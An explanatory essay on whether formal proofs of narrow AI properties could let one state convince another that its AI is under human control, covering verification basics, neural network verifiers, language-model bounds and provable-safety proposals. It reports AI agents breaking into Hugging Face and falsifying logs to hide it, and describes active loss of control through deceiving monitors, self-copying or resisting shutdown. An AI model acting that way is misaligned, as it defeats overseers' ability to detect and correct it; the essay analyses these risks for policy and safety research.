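# Whether proofs of narrow properties can show other states that an AI is under control

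## What a proof certifies and what a control claim asserts

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. Engineers have used it for decades on microprocessors, railway signalling, aircraft software and cryptographic code, where a rare fault can kill people or lose a great deal of money. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) and get exact but narrow results, such as a proof that a network's output stays between two bounds or that the software around a model never sends a certain command. A government assessing a rival's AI programme wants to know something much broader, which is whether the rival's people control their AI systems and will stay in control. Whether narrow proofs could help with that depends on what a proof establishes and on what a government asserts when it claims that its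 AI is under control.

### The parts of a formal proof

A formal proof is a machine-checkable derivation showing that a mathematical description of a system satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions.

Suppose a company lets an AI model make payments, and puts a short program between the model and the bank. The program has a spending limit *L* and keeps a running total *t* of the money it has paid out. When the model requests a payment *r*, the program sends it if *t + r ≤ L* and sets the total to *t + r*. Otherwise it blocks the request and leaves *t* unchanged. The company wants to prove that the model can never spend more than *L*.

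The system description is the rule just given, written in a language with an exact meaning. The specification is the exact mathematical statement of the property that the proof must establish, here *t ≤ L* at all times. The world model describes mathematically the environment in which the property holds. In this case, the bank pays out exactly what the program sends, and there is no other route to the account. The assumptions are that *L* is not negative and that *t* starts at zero.

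The proof is short. At the start *t* = 0, so *t ≤ L*. Suppose *t ≤ L* holds before some request. If the program pays, the new total is *t + r*, and the program has just checked that *t + r ≤ L*. If the program blocks the request, the total doesn't change. Either way *t ≤ L* still holds afterwards, so it holds after any number of requests. Computer scientists use the term invariant for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

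The proof assumes nothing about the AI model, so the theorem holds even if the model is brilliant, broken or hostile. This is a large part of the appeal of proving things about the containment layer, the ordinary software that turns a model's outputs into actions in the world. Whether the theorem limits actual spending, however, depends on how other systems behave. Suppose the bank ignores any payment of a negative amount. A request for −1,000 then lowers *t* by 1,000 although no money has come back, and the model can overspend by that sum. The proof contains no error and *t ≤ L* remains true, but the ledger no longer matches the bank account. The bank's behaviour, the compiler and the processor all belong to the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for it to hold of the deployed system.

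The spending limit is a narrow property, meaning one that engineers can state in terms of defined inputs, outputs, actions or states. Another example, common in work on neural networks, is local robustness, which means the system makes the same decision for every input within a set distance of a given one. For a classifier *f*, an image *x₀* and a distance *ε*, this means *f(x) = f(x₀)* for every *x* with ‖*x − x₀*‖ ≤ *ε*.

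Proofs are interesting between rivals because a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by giving two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. His search was long, but anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the factors. The two factors are a certificate, which is a proof, or data from which a proof can be rebuilt, that another party can check without trusting whoever produced it. For software, a fairly small program checks the proof line by line and accepts a line only if it follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules, so it rejects a forged step no matter who wrote it. A suspicious government could write its own checker and run it on its own machines.

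The other state would still have to read the theorem. A proof checker will confirm a valid proof even if the statement it proves is unimportant, and it can't help decide whether the system description matches anything in a real data centre.

### Why tests and statistics give something different

If *t* and *r* are each 32-bit numbers, the payment program could receive 2⁶⁴ combinations of them. The proof covers all of them in a paragraph, but testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, so testers try only a sample. A test run with no failures doesn't show whether inputs outside the sample would cause one.

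A sample of test runs can also be used to bound a system's failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. So 10,000 clean runs support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.03%. A system that handles a million requests a day could fail about 300 times a day at that rate. The bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs. This assumption fails if an attacker chooses the inputs, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that some models have begun to show this kind of evaluation awareness.

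A proof that covers every input in a set doesn't rely on a sample of tests that a model could recognise. But tests have the advantage of running the actual system, whereas a proof concerns a description of it. Formal proof is a tool for verification, which asks whether a system meets its specification. Casper and Mindermann distinguish this from validation, which asks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or society. The payment program in the negative-request example passes verification but fails validation.

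### The language of human control

Officials in Beijing and Washington already talk about human control in terms far broader than any specification. When Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Earlier that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported. A control claim would go further than these statements of aims, because it is one state's assertion to another that its own AI systems are, and will remain, under human control.

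The two governments have opened a forum where such claims could come up. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House using "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, where Beijing uses "AI". Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already presided over a first round of the dialogue that month, as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

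Some of the basic terms were still unsettled after that round. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) on what the November talks should cover, cites people connected with the Chinese negotiating team, who said that time had been short and that specific questions would wait until November. The first questions it lists are what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. It then lists the rules for reporting, which would settle which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens if a side fails to report one.

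Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides confirmed that the next round of their dialogue would be on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent expected that round to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, the commentator Gilad Abiri likewise proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before release.

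### Loss of control, active and passive

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. This is a serious failure of control, but it falls short of loss of control as long as people can find such agents and shut them down. Casper and Mindermann treat behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control.

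People can lose control of AI in two ways. In the active case, AI systems work against human control, for example by deceiving the people who monitor them, copying themselves elsewhere or resisting shutdown. In the passive case, no system disobeys anyone. People hand over decisions because the machine is faster or cheaper, until they can no longer follow what it does or take the decisions back without serious loss. Researchers call the slow, society-wide form gradual disempowerment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that under wartime pressure, and without clear limits on what must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations. AI companies may be moving toward a similar reliance. Casper and Mindermann note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to understand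 the system of oversight.

Engineers use the word "control" more narrowly. The glossary of the Singapore document defines it as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. A company can do plenty of that and still be losing control in the sense that worries a rival.

### The two statements side by side

The typical result of formal verification has this form:

> For every input in set *X*, system *S* in world model *M* satisfies property *P*.

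A control claim, spelled out, has this one:

> No AI system of this state, declared or not, now or after updates, will escape human control in the actual world.

To get from the theorem to the claim, a state would have to add at least the following:

1. *X* must grow from a set that the prover chose to everything the system will ever meet, including inputs that an attacker designs.
2. Someone must show that the machines in the data centre really run what *S* describes.
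3. The result must survive change. Developers retrain models and connect them to new tools, and a proof about last month's version does not automatically carry over.
4. The theorem concerns one system, and the claim concerns all of them: secret military projects, private companies' internal models, and systems that the government itself has never heard of. Models with published weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) are awkward here, because anyone abroad can download and alter them, and it is unclear which state's claim should then cover the result.
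5. *M* must give way to the actual world, with whatever the authors of *M* left out, such as a forgotten network connection or an employee whom the model talks into copying a file.
6. *P* must be "under human control", or else something that implies it.
7. The rival must have grounds to believe all this, probably without seeing the weights, the code or the buildings.

The argument for control depends on all seven additions being sound, as well as the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival gives each addition an independent 95% chance of being sound. Even with a perfect proof, it should put the control claim at about 70%. Removing all doubt about one addition raises that to about 74%. For undeclared systems, 95% looks generous, so a state that wants to persuade a rival may gain little from a stronger theorem and a lot from work on the weakest addition.

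### Escape and deliberate use

A rival may fear that an AI will escape its operators' control, and may also fear that the operators will keep control and use the AI to attack the rival's power grid. A control claim addresses only the first fear. It may even increase the second, since an AI that reliably follows orders is a more dependable weapon. The November understanding on military decisions has the same limit, because an attack that a human ordered would fully comply with it.

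Speaking to VOA about the planned incident channel, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution similarly distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks. The victim may be unable to tell which has happened. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A successful control claim would make that harder in one respect. Once a state has convinced its rival that its AI cannot escape, it can no longer plausibly call an intrusion an accident, because either the claim was false or someone ordered the intrusion.

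### Technical and conceptual gaps

Two kinds of gap separate a theorem from a control claim. A technical gap is one that better tools, more computation or more engineering could close without changing the question. For example, a neural network verifier, a program that searches for proofs about a network's outputs, may prove local robustness for a small network but run out of time on one a thousand times larger. It is clear what a proof for the larger network would have to show, and a faster method could find one.

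Even perfect tools would leave a conceptual gap, because people disagree about what to prove or because proving it would not address the worry. Suppose an officer spends three seconds approving each target that a machine recommends. Engineers could prove that the weapon never fires without the officer's approval, which is an invariant much like the spending limit. But no prover can settle whether the officer is in control until someone decides what control requires. TechRadar notes that the two governments still have to decide what level of human participation would satisfy the understanding between them. Scientists have not fully settled what control requires either, since Casper and Mindermann list clear and usable red lines for control-undermining AI among the priorities for research.

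One way to sort doubts is to imagine a machine that instantly settles any precise mathematical statement. If the machine would remove a doubt, the gap is technical. A doubt that remains can also be technical. For example, the machine couldn't reveal an undeclared data centre, because nobody would give it a description of what runs there. But whether the data centre exists is a clear question that better inspection might answer, so this gap is technical too, though formal proof is the wrong tool for closing it.

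## What can be proved about AI systems today

A neural network, like the payment program, has too many possible inputs to test one by one. Verifiers instead take a whole set of inputs at once and calculate which outputs the network could produce. They use bounds and case splitting, both of which can be shown in an example small enough to work through by hand.

### A proof by hand

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, *z*. In verification work this function is most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, *z*), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is called "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

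Take a network with two inputs, two such units and one output:

> *h₁* = max(0, *x₁ − x₂*)
>
> *h₂* = max(0, *x₁ + x₂* − 1)
>
> *y* = *h₁ + h₂*

Each input can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 0.3.

The method that needs the least computation tracks only the smallest and largest values each quantity can take. The difference *x₁ − x₂* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h₁* lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum *x₁ + x₂* − 1 also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h₂* has the same range as *h₁*. Adding the two upper bounds proves that *y* ≤ 0.4, but this does not settle the question about 0.3.

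The bound is loose because the two units share their inputs. *h₁* reaches 0.2 only if *x₂* = 0.4, and *h₂* reaches 0.2 only if *x₂* = 0.6, so they cannot both reach 0.2 at once. Interval bounds treat each unit separately, which discards this constraint at the first step, and later steps cannot recover it. In a deep network, the slack in each layer feeds into the next, and the final bounds can become too wide to prove anything useful.

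Case splitting recovers the connection. Once a case fixes which units are on, the max disappears and *y* is an ordinary linear formula.

| *h₁* | *h₂* | *y* | Upper bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | *x₁ − x₂* | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| off | on | *x₁ + x₂* − 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 |
| on | on | 2*x₁* − 1 | 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 |

Every allowed input falls under one of these four cases, so *y* never exceeds 0.2, and the property holds with a margin. The value 0.2 occurs, for example, at *x₁* = 0.6 and *x₂* = 0.4.

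A cleverer bound can sometimes avoid the cases altogether. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line 0.5*z* + 0.1. Using that line for both units gives

> *y* ≤ 0.5(*x₁ − x₂*) + 0.1 + 0.5(*x₁ + x₂* − 1) + 0.1 = *x₁* − 0.3 ≤ 0.3

The *x₂* terms cancel, which plain intervals don't take into account. The resulting bound is just tight ento reach 0.3, but not to prove *y* ≤ 0.25. To prove that, a verifier would have to split the problem into cases, or divide an input's range into pieces, and compute bounds again on each part. Computer scientists call this loop branch and bound.

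### How the cases multiply

Each unit is either on or off, so *n* units have 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns. In some networks, all of them occur. Suppose a network has *n* inputs between 0 and 1, and input *xᵢ* feeds its own unit max(0, *xᵢ* − 0.5). Every pattern then arises from some input, so a verifier that checks the patterns one by one can't rule any out. For 300 units, that makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

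In practice verifiers skip most of the cases, because many units can't change state within the input set. If *x₁* in the hand example ran only from 0.56 to 0.60 and *x₂* from 0.46 to 0.50, both units would always be on, leaving one case to check. Smaller input sets are therefore easier to prove things about, which partly explains why so many published results concern small neighbourhoods of one image.

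Verification also has a theoretical limit. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method always finds them quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and the units are arranged so that the output reaches 1 exactly when the variables satisfy every clause of the puzzle. Proving that the output stays below 1 then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

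A counterexample is always easy to check, like Cole's factors, because anyone can feed the input to the network and see the property fail. A proof that no counterexample exists may be long, and most computer scientists expect that some true properties of this kind have no short proof. For some networks, then, even a fully cooperative state might have no short certificate to give other states.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

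The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks to choose its advice. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to various turns. Each has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, including weights).

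Until then, dedicated verifiers had handled networks with a single hidden layer and 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues adapted the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Their algorithm lets a unit temporarily break the max(0, *z*) rule during the search, then repairs the violation. It considers the unit's on and off cases separately only if repairs don't work. They proved, for instance, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never advise it if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs leave the advice unchanged.

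Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. Eight years later, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported that three verifiers had each settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The verifiers proved the property in 139 checks and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample here is a situation in which a prototype network gives advice that the specification forbids.

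ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to formal proof. Its inputs are physical quantities such as speed and course, so an engineer can define "far away" as a number and cover a range of flight situations with one theorem. An engineer can't do the same for an image classifier, because nobody has a formula for the set of pixel values that show a stop sign.

### Robustness around chosen inputs

Researchers who verify image classifiers mostly settle for local robustness, which needs no such formula. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and answers with the highest. If *s*_c is the score of the label *c* that the network gives to a chosen image *x₀*, the verifier has to show that

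> *s*_c(*x*) − *s*_j(*x*) > 0 for every other label *j* and every *x* with ‖*x − x₀*‖ ≤ *ε*

The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, so the condition allows every pixel to shift by up to *ε* at the same time. Robustness then becomes a bound on outputs, and the methods from the hand example apply directly.

Each such proof covers far more inputs than testing could, but only a tiny fraction of those possible. Images in one common research dataset are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may go up or down by at most one, a proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. A million proofs, each around a different photograph, would still cover only a tiny fraction of them, and would apply to a new photograph only if it were almost identical to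 one of the million.

Local robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a network that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust. Closeness in pixel values doesn't match well with what people mean by similar images, because tilting the camera slightly can change nearly every pixel by more than *ε*.

Some researchers describe the input set more naturally. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark for indoor robots in which the camera moves, but only by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another benchmark, a second network generates sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks whether the classifier reads all of them correctly. The best verifier settled all 72 checks, proving 65 and refuting 7. Each proof covers every image that the generator can produce from the allowed settings, but it doesn't show whether the generator produces the distortions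 that occur in real life.

### The scale of the 2025 results

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which research groups run their verifiers on the same problems and similar hardware. The rules cap the total time limit for a benchmark at six hours, so a benchmark with 200 problems allows an average of less than two minutes for each. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The organisers' site, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists the next round for 24–25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

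The 2025 winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines straight-line bounds like the one above with branch and bound, and runs on a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues give these results for it, among others:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per check | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images (100 labels) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
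| TinyImageNet images (200 labels) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | within the six-hour cap | 17 | 1 | 0 |

It settled 2,575 of about 2,700 checks (95%) across the competition's main track, but 1,080 of those checks come from one benchmark with tiny networks, which makes the figure look better than it is. Selection can also make results look worse. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the benchmark's proposers removed images that a simple method could already verify, so the solved shares are lower than they would be on a random sample. The table therefore shows what kinds of problem are within reach, but gives little indication of what share of all robustness properties a verifier could prove.

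A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled every check on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% of checks on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. There were only 18 VGG16 checks, ranging from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values.

The transformer result matters more here because today's language models are built on transformers. Transformers multiply computed quantities by one another and use exponentials. A verifier can describe a ReLU exactly with two cases, one for each of its straight pieces, but an exponential has no straight pieces, so the verifier can only bound the curve between straight lines and split its range into ever smaller parts. The two transformers in the benchmark have two or three layers, and their designers had shrunk and simplified them to make verification feasible.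 They classify roughly 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many as the benchmark transformers.

The way a network is written also affects how easily tools can verify it. One benchmark takes known problems and rewrites their networks to compute exactly the same function with more units whose state is uncertain. α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of these problems, and the next best tool settled 35%. A developer who wanted provable networks could try training them to be easy to verify, and some of the competition's networks were trained with that aim.

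A government could use far more computing power than two minutes on one graphics processor. How much that would help depends on how the work grows. In the worst case, each extra uncertain unit doubles the work, so a million times more computing power handles about 20 more units. Better algorithms have helped more than that, as they did for ACAS Xu, and in either case the gap is technical.

Most of these results are also not certificates. To refute a property, a verifier must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run. When it reports a property as proved, it supplies only that verdict, which stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. On one benchmark of 50 false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but two other verifiers reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the properties. The benchmark's designers regard such a report as a likely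 sign of a bug, though rounding errors, which differ between machines, complicate some of the competition's disputes.

A suspicious rival would need the proof itself. For the hand example, that would be the table of four cases, each with one line of arithmetic to check. For a real network, it could be a tree with millions of cases, which a simple program could still check one at a time. Kaulen and colleagues name making proofs compulsory as a longer-term goal for the competition.

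### Controllers that stay within limits

All the results described so far concern a single pass through a network. But control depends on what happens over time, because each action changes the situation in which the system acts next. To account for this, researchers prove invariants, as with the spending limit, but for a neural network that steers a machine.

A hypothetical drone should stay within 1 metre of a line. Its position *x* is measured in metres from the line, negative on the left. At each step the controller moves the drone by *u* and wind pushes it by *w*, at most 0.1 metres either way, so the new position is *x + u + w*. The controller is a network with two ReLU units, *u* = −0.5 max(0, *x*) + 0.5 max(0, −*x*), which simplifies to *u* = −0.5*x*. The drone starts within half a metre of the line.

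One way to prove safety is to find a barrier function, which gives every state a number and separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

1. *B(x)* ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. *B(x)* > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If *B(x)* ≤ 0, then *B* is also at most 0 at the next state, whatever the wind does within its limits.

For the drone, *B(x)* = |*x*| − 1 works. It is negative at every starting position and positive at every unsafe one. The third condition holds because, if |*x*| ≤ 1, the next position, 0.5*x + w*, is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 metres from the line. The drone therefore starts on the safe side of the barrier and can never cross it.

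Plain intervals would fail here too. They would include the case where *x* is 1 and *u* is 0.5, which cannot happen because the controller never pushes outwards, and the resulting bound would put the drone up to 1.6 metres away. Verifiers avoid this by bounding the controller, the physics and the barrier together as one large network.

The other common method computes reachable sets, the positions the system could occupy after one step, two steps and so on. The drone starts between −0.5 and 0.5. After one step it lies between −0.35 and 0.35, and after two between −0.275 and 0.275. Such a calculation normally covers only the steps computed. But here the set after one step fits inside the starting set, which proves that the drone will stay between −0.5 and 0.5 at every later step.

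These proofs cover a whole range of states instead of small neighbourhoods around samples, so they look much more like statements about control, but their scale is modest. In 2025, VNN-COMP included a benchmark of neural safety certificates, which are networks that serve as the barrier function. The networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the control tasks had two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 checks, proving six and refuting six. A second benchmark tests whether a controller brings a simulated flying robot back toward a stable state. The verifier has to show that a quantity *V*, which works like distance from that state, keeps falling. α,β-CROWN proved this for 68 of 80 regions and found a counterexample in each of the other 12.

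In the flying-robot benchmark, the physics is a small neural network trained to imitate the robot's motion, so the proof is about how the controller would behave in that imitation. The drone proof also depends on its world model, as the spending proof depended on the bank. If a drone is 1 metre from the line, a gust that pushes it 0.6 metres could leave it 1.1 metres away. Engineers can measure the wind and add a margin, but nobody has comparable equations for the people, computer systems and markets that a general-purpose AI agent acts on.

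### What researchers bound for language models

These methods are poorly suited to language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens. Prompts that differ only slightly from a given one do not form a natural set of inputs to verify either, because adding a single "not" can reverse a request. Models also usually generate text by drawing one token at a time at random, so whether the output has a given property is often a matter of probability.

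Some work verifies a small network next to the language model rather than the language model itself. The benchmark with 1,080 checks does this for users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot, and for requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small classifier learns from those lists to recognise such sentences. Each sentence also has a set of generated rewordings, and the benchmark uses the smallest box, in the space of those 30 numbers, that contains them all. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

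Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 checks, proving 433 and refuting 647. A refutation may not reflect a real failure, since the offending point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. New rewordings may also land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the numbers it classifies.

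Three frameworks published in 2025 bound the probability that a language model produces a bad output. BEAVER computes deterministic bounds for one prompt at a time. A language model computes an exact probability for each possible next token, so the possible responses form a tree with a known probability on every branch. BEAVER explores the tree and adds up the probabilities. It handles rules that, once broken, stay broken however the text continues, such as a ban on revealing an email address, so it can stop exploring a branch as soon as the address appears.

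Suppose after some exploration the finished, clean responses have a total probability of 0.90, the branches that break the rule have 0.02, and the unexplored branches have 0.08. The probability of a clean response then lies between 0.90 and 0.98. This range requires no sampling and has no confidence level, and more computing time narrows it. But it holds only for that prompt and that way of drawing tokens, and only for rules that a program can check.

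C3LLM and Lumos cover many prompts, but their guarantees are statistical. C3LLM bounds the probability that a model gives a catastrophic response during a conversation of several turns. It links related questions in a graph and draws conversations by moving through the graph at random. Lumos lets a user write a short program that generates prompts at random, and bounds how often the system fails on prompts from that program. Both run the model on a sample and calculate a confidence interval. If 35 of 50 sampled conversations included a catastrophic response, for example, the standard 95% interval would run from about 55% to 82%.

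An interval like that is good evidence that a model is dangerous, because it shows that bad responses are common under a specified distribution of prompts. It is much weaker evidence of safety because, as with any sampled test, an attacker can use prompts outside the distribution the user chose. Someone also has to decide what counts as catastrophic. Taking more samples narrows the interval but doesn't solve either problem.

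### The verdict on frontier systems

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. But it concludes that, with the models and methods of the time, neither formal verification nor other quantitative techniques could give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Yoshua Bengio and five others wrote the initial draft, which was discussed at a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The drafting committee included scientists from Berkeley and from Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the US or Chinese government would find it hard to dismiss the conclusion as the other side's opinion.

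The 2026 edition repeats the conclusion almost word for word. Casper and Mindermann add that current methods are neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems, and that successful research could support high-confidence safety assurances for "some AI systems". Both editions still include a role for formal verification of AI-written code, the software scaffolding around a model, and containment measures.

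## The view that safety proofs could carry the claim

Some researchers accept that nobody can verify today's large language models, but still expect proofs to support something close to a full control claim one day. They would either replace the language model with software that is easier to prove things about, or check each of the model's outputs before it takes effect. In the boldest version of this view, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof "the only path to controllable AGI" in *Provably safe systems*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro works at the research group Beneficial AI Research.

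### Why only proof would do

Tegmark and Omohundro plan for an AI that is hostile and cleverer than the people defending against it. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a capable enough AI may find that sequence.

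They then consider a world that happens to be safe but where nobody has the proofs. People there would have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manufacture, unlike a valid proof of a false statement. In their words, "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what is provably impossible".

The first step is sound for a finite machine that someone has described exactly, because a proof could list every state. But a program with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, and the hardness result for neural networks suggests that a shortcut won't always exist. So a developer who fails to find a proof learns little about whether the system has a flaw. I think the second step matters more between rivals, since each government has good reason to suspect evidence the other prepared.

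Both authors would have neural networks discover useful algorithms and AI then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, an idea that dates from the 1990s. Chips would check the proof and would not run anything without one. The authors do not propose to prove things about language models, whose workings they call "far too messy" for easy verification.

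The chips are meant to deal with undeclared systems. If every powerful chip ran only certified code, a secret project would have nothing to run on. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global standard that binds every provider of powerful hardware. The standard would not cover chips already sold, and one major manufacturer that stayed out could undo it.

### What AI does to the price of a proof

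Until recently, finding the proofs would have taken too much labour for this plan to be practical. Tegmark and Omohundro say that experts needed "gargantuan effort" to prove the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, but they expect AI to take over the search for proofs. By their account, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% two years later.

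Breaking a proof into parts also makes it easier to find. If a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol has two options, there are about a trillion candidates, but two separate proofs of 20 symbols have only about two million between them. The checker, which AI must never write, is small. One for Metamath takes 300 lines of Python, so even if AI writes the code and the proof, people need to understand only those lines and the specification.

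Proofs about code have kept getting easier to produce. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate for automatically proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. In a harder task that he calls vericoding, a person writes only the specification and AI produces both the code and the proof. AI succeeded at this in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages with tools for checking proofs. His group is also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

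All of this concerns ordinary software whose purpose someone can write down. The plan also needs AI to turn what a neural network has learned into code, which these figures don't measure. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. He points out that cats can't code at all, while people can write down a modest part of what they know. He and Omohundro had earlier acknowledged that perhaps only an AGI could explain itself this well, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's internals and extract the algorithms.

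Even if this approach succeeded completely, the original network would stay in the laboratory and keep discovering algorithms. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise, so an AI can cause trouble abroad before anyone releases it. A claim that the AI is under control would therefore have to cover the original network as well as the certified code.

### World model, specification and verifier

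*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that can work without changing the network. The AI's output takes effect only if a verifier can show that its consequences are acceptable. The guarantee doesn't depend on understanding how the AI produced the output. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex.

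The three components are a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model should cover every effect that bears on safety, and the specification should ideally set a level of risk that society has chosen collectively. If the verifier can't find a proof, it may instead give a bound on the probability of a violation. The world model takes this approach beyond most neural network results so far, because it lets a proof connect an output to an outcome in the world.

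Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 2: a standard set of tests |
| 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
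| 4: models that provably follow from the laws of physics | 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 5: none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The proposal requires a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Level 8 is the lowest level at which a finite search comes with a measure of how much it left uncovered. A single system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous model of the people around it.

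A bound on real-world harm also has to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that a system stays safe for *n* steps according to the model, and the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. The system then stays safe in reality with probability at least

> (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

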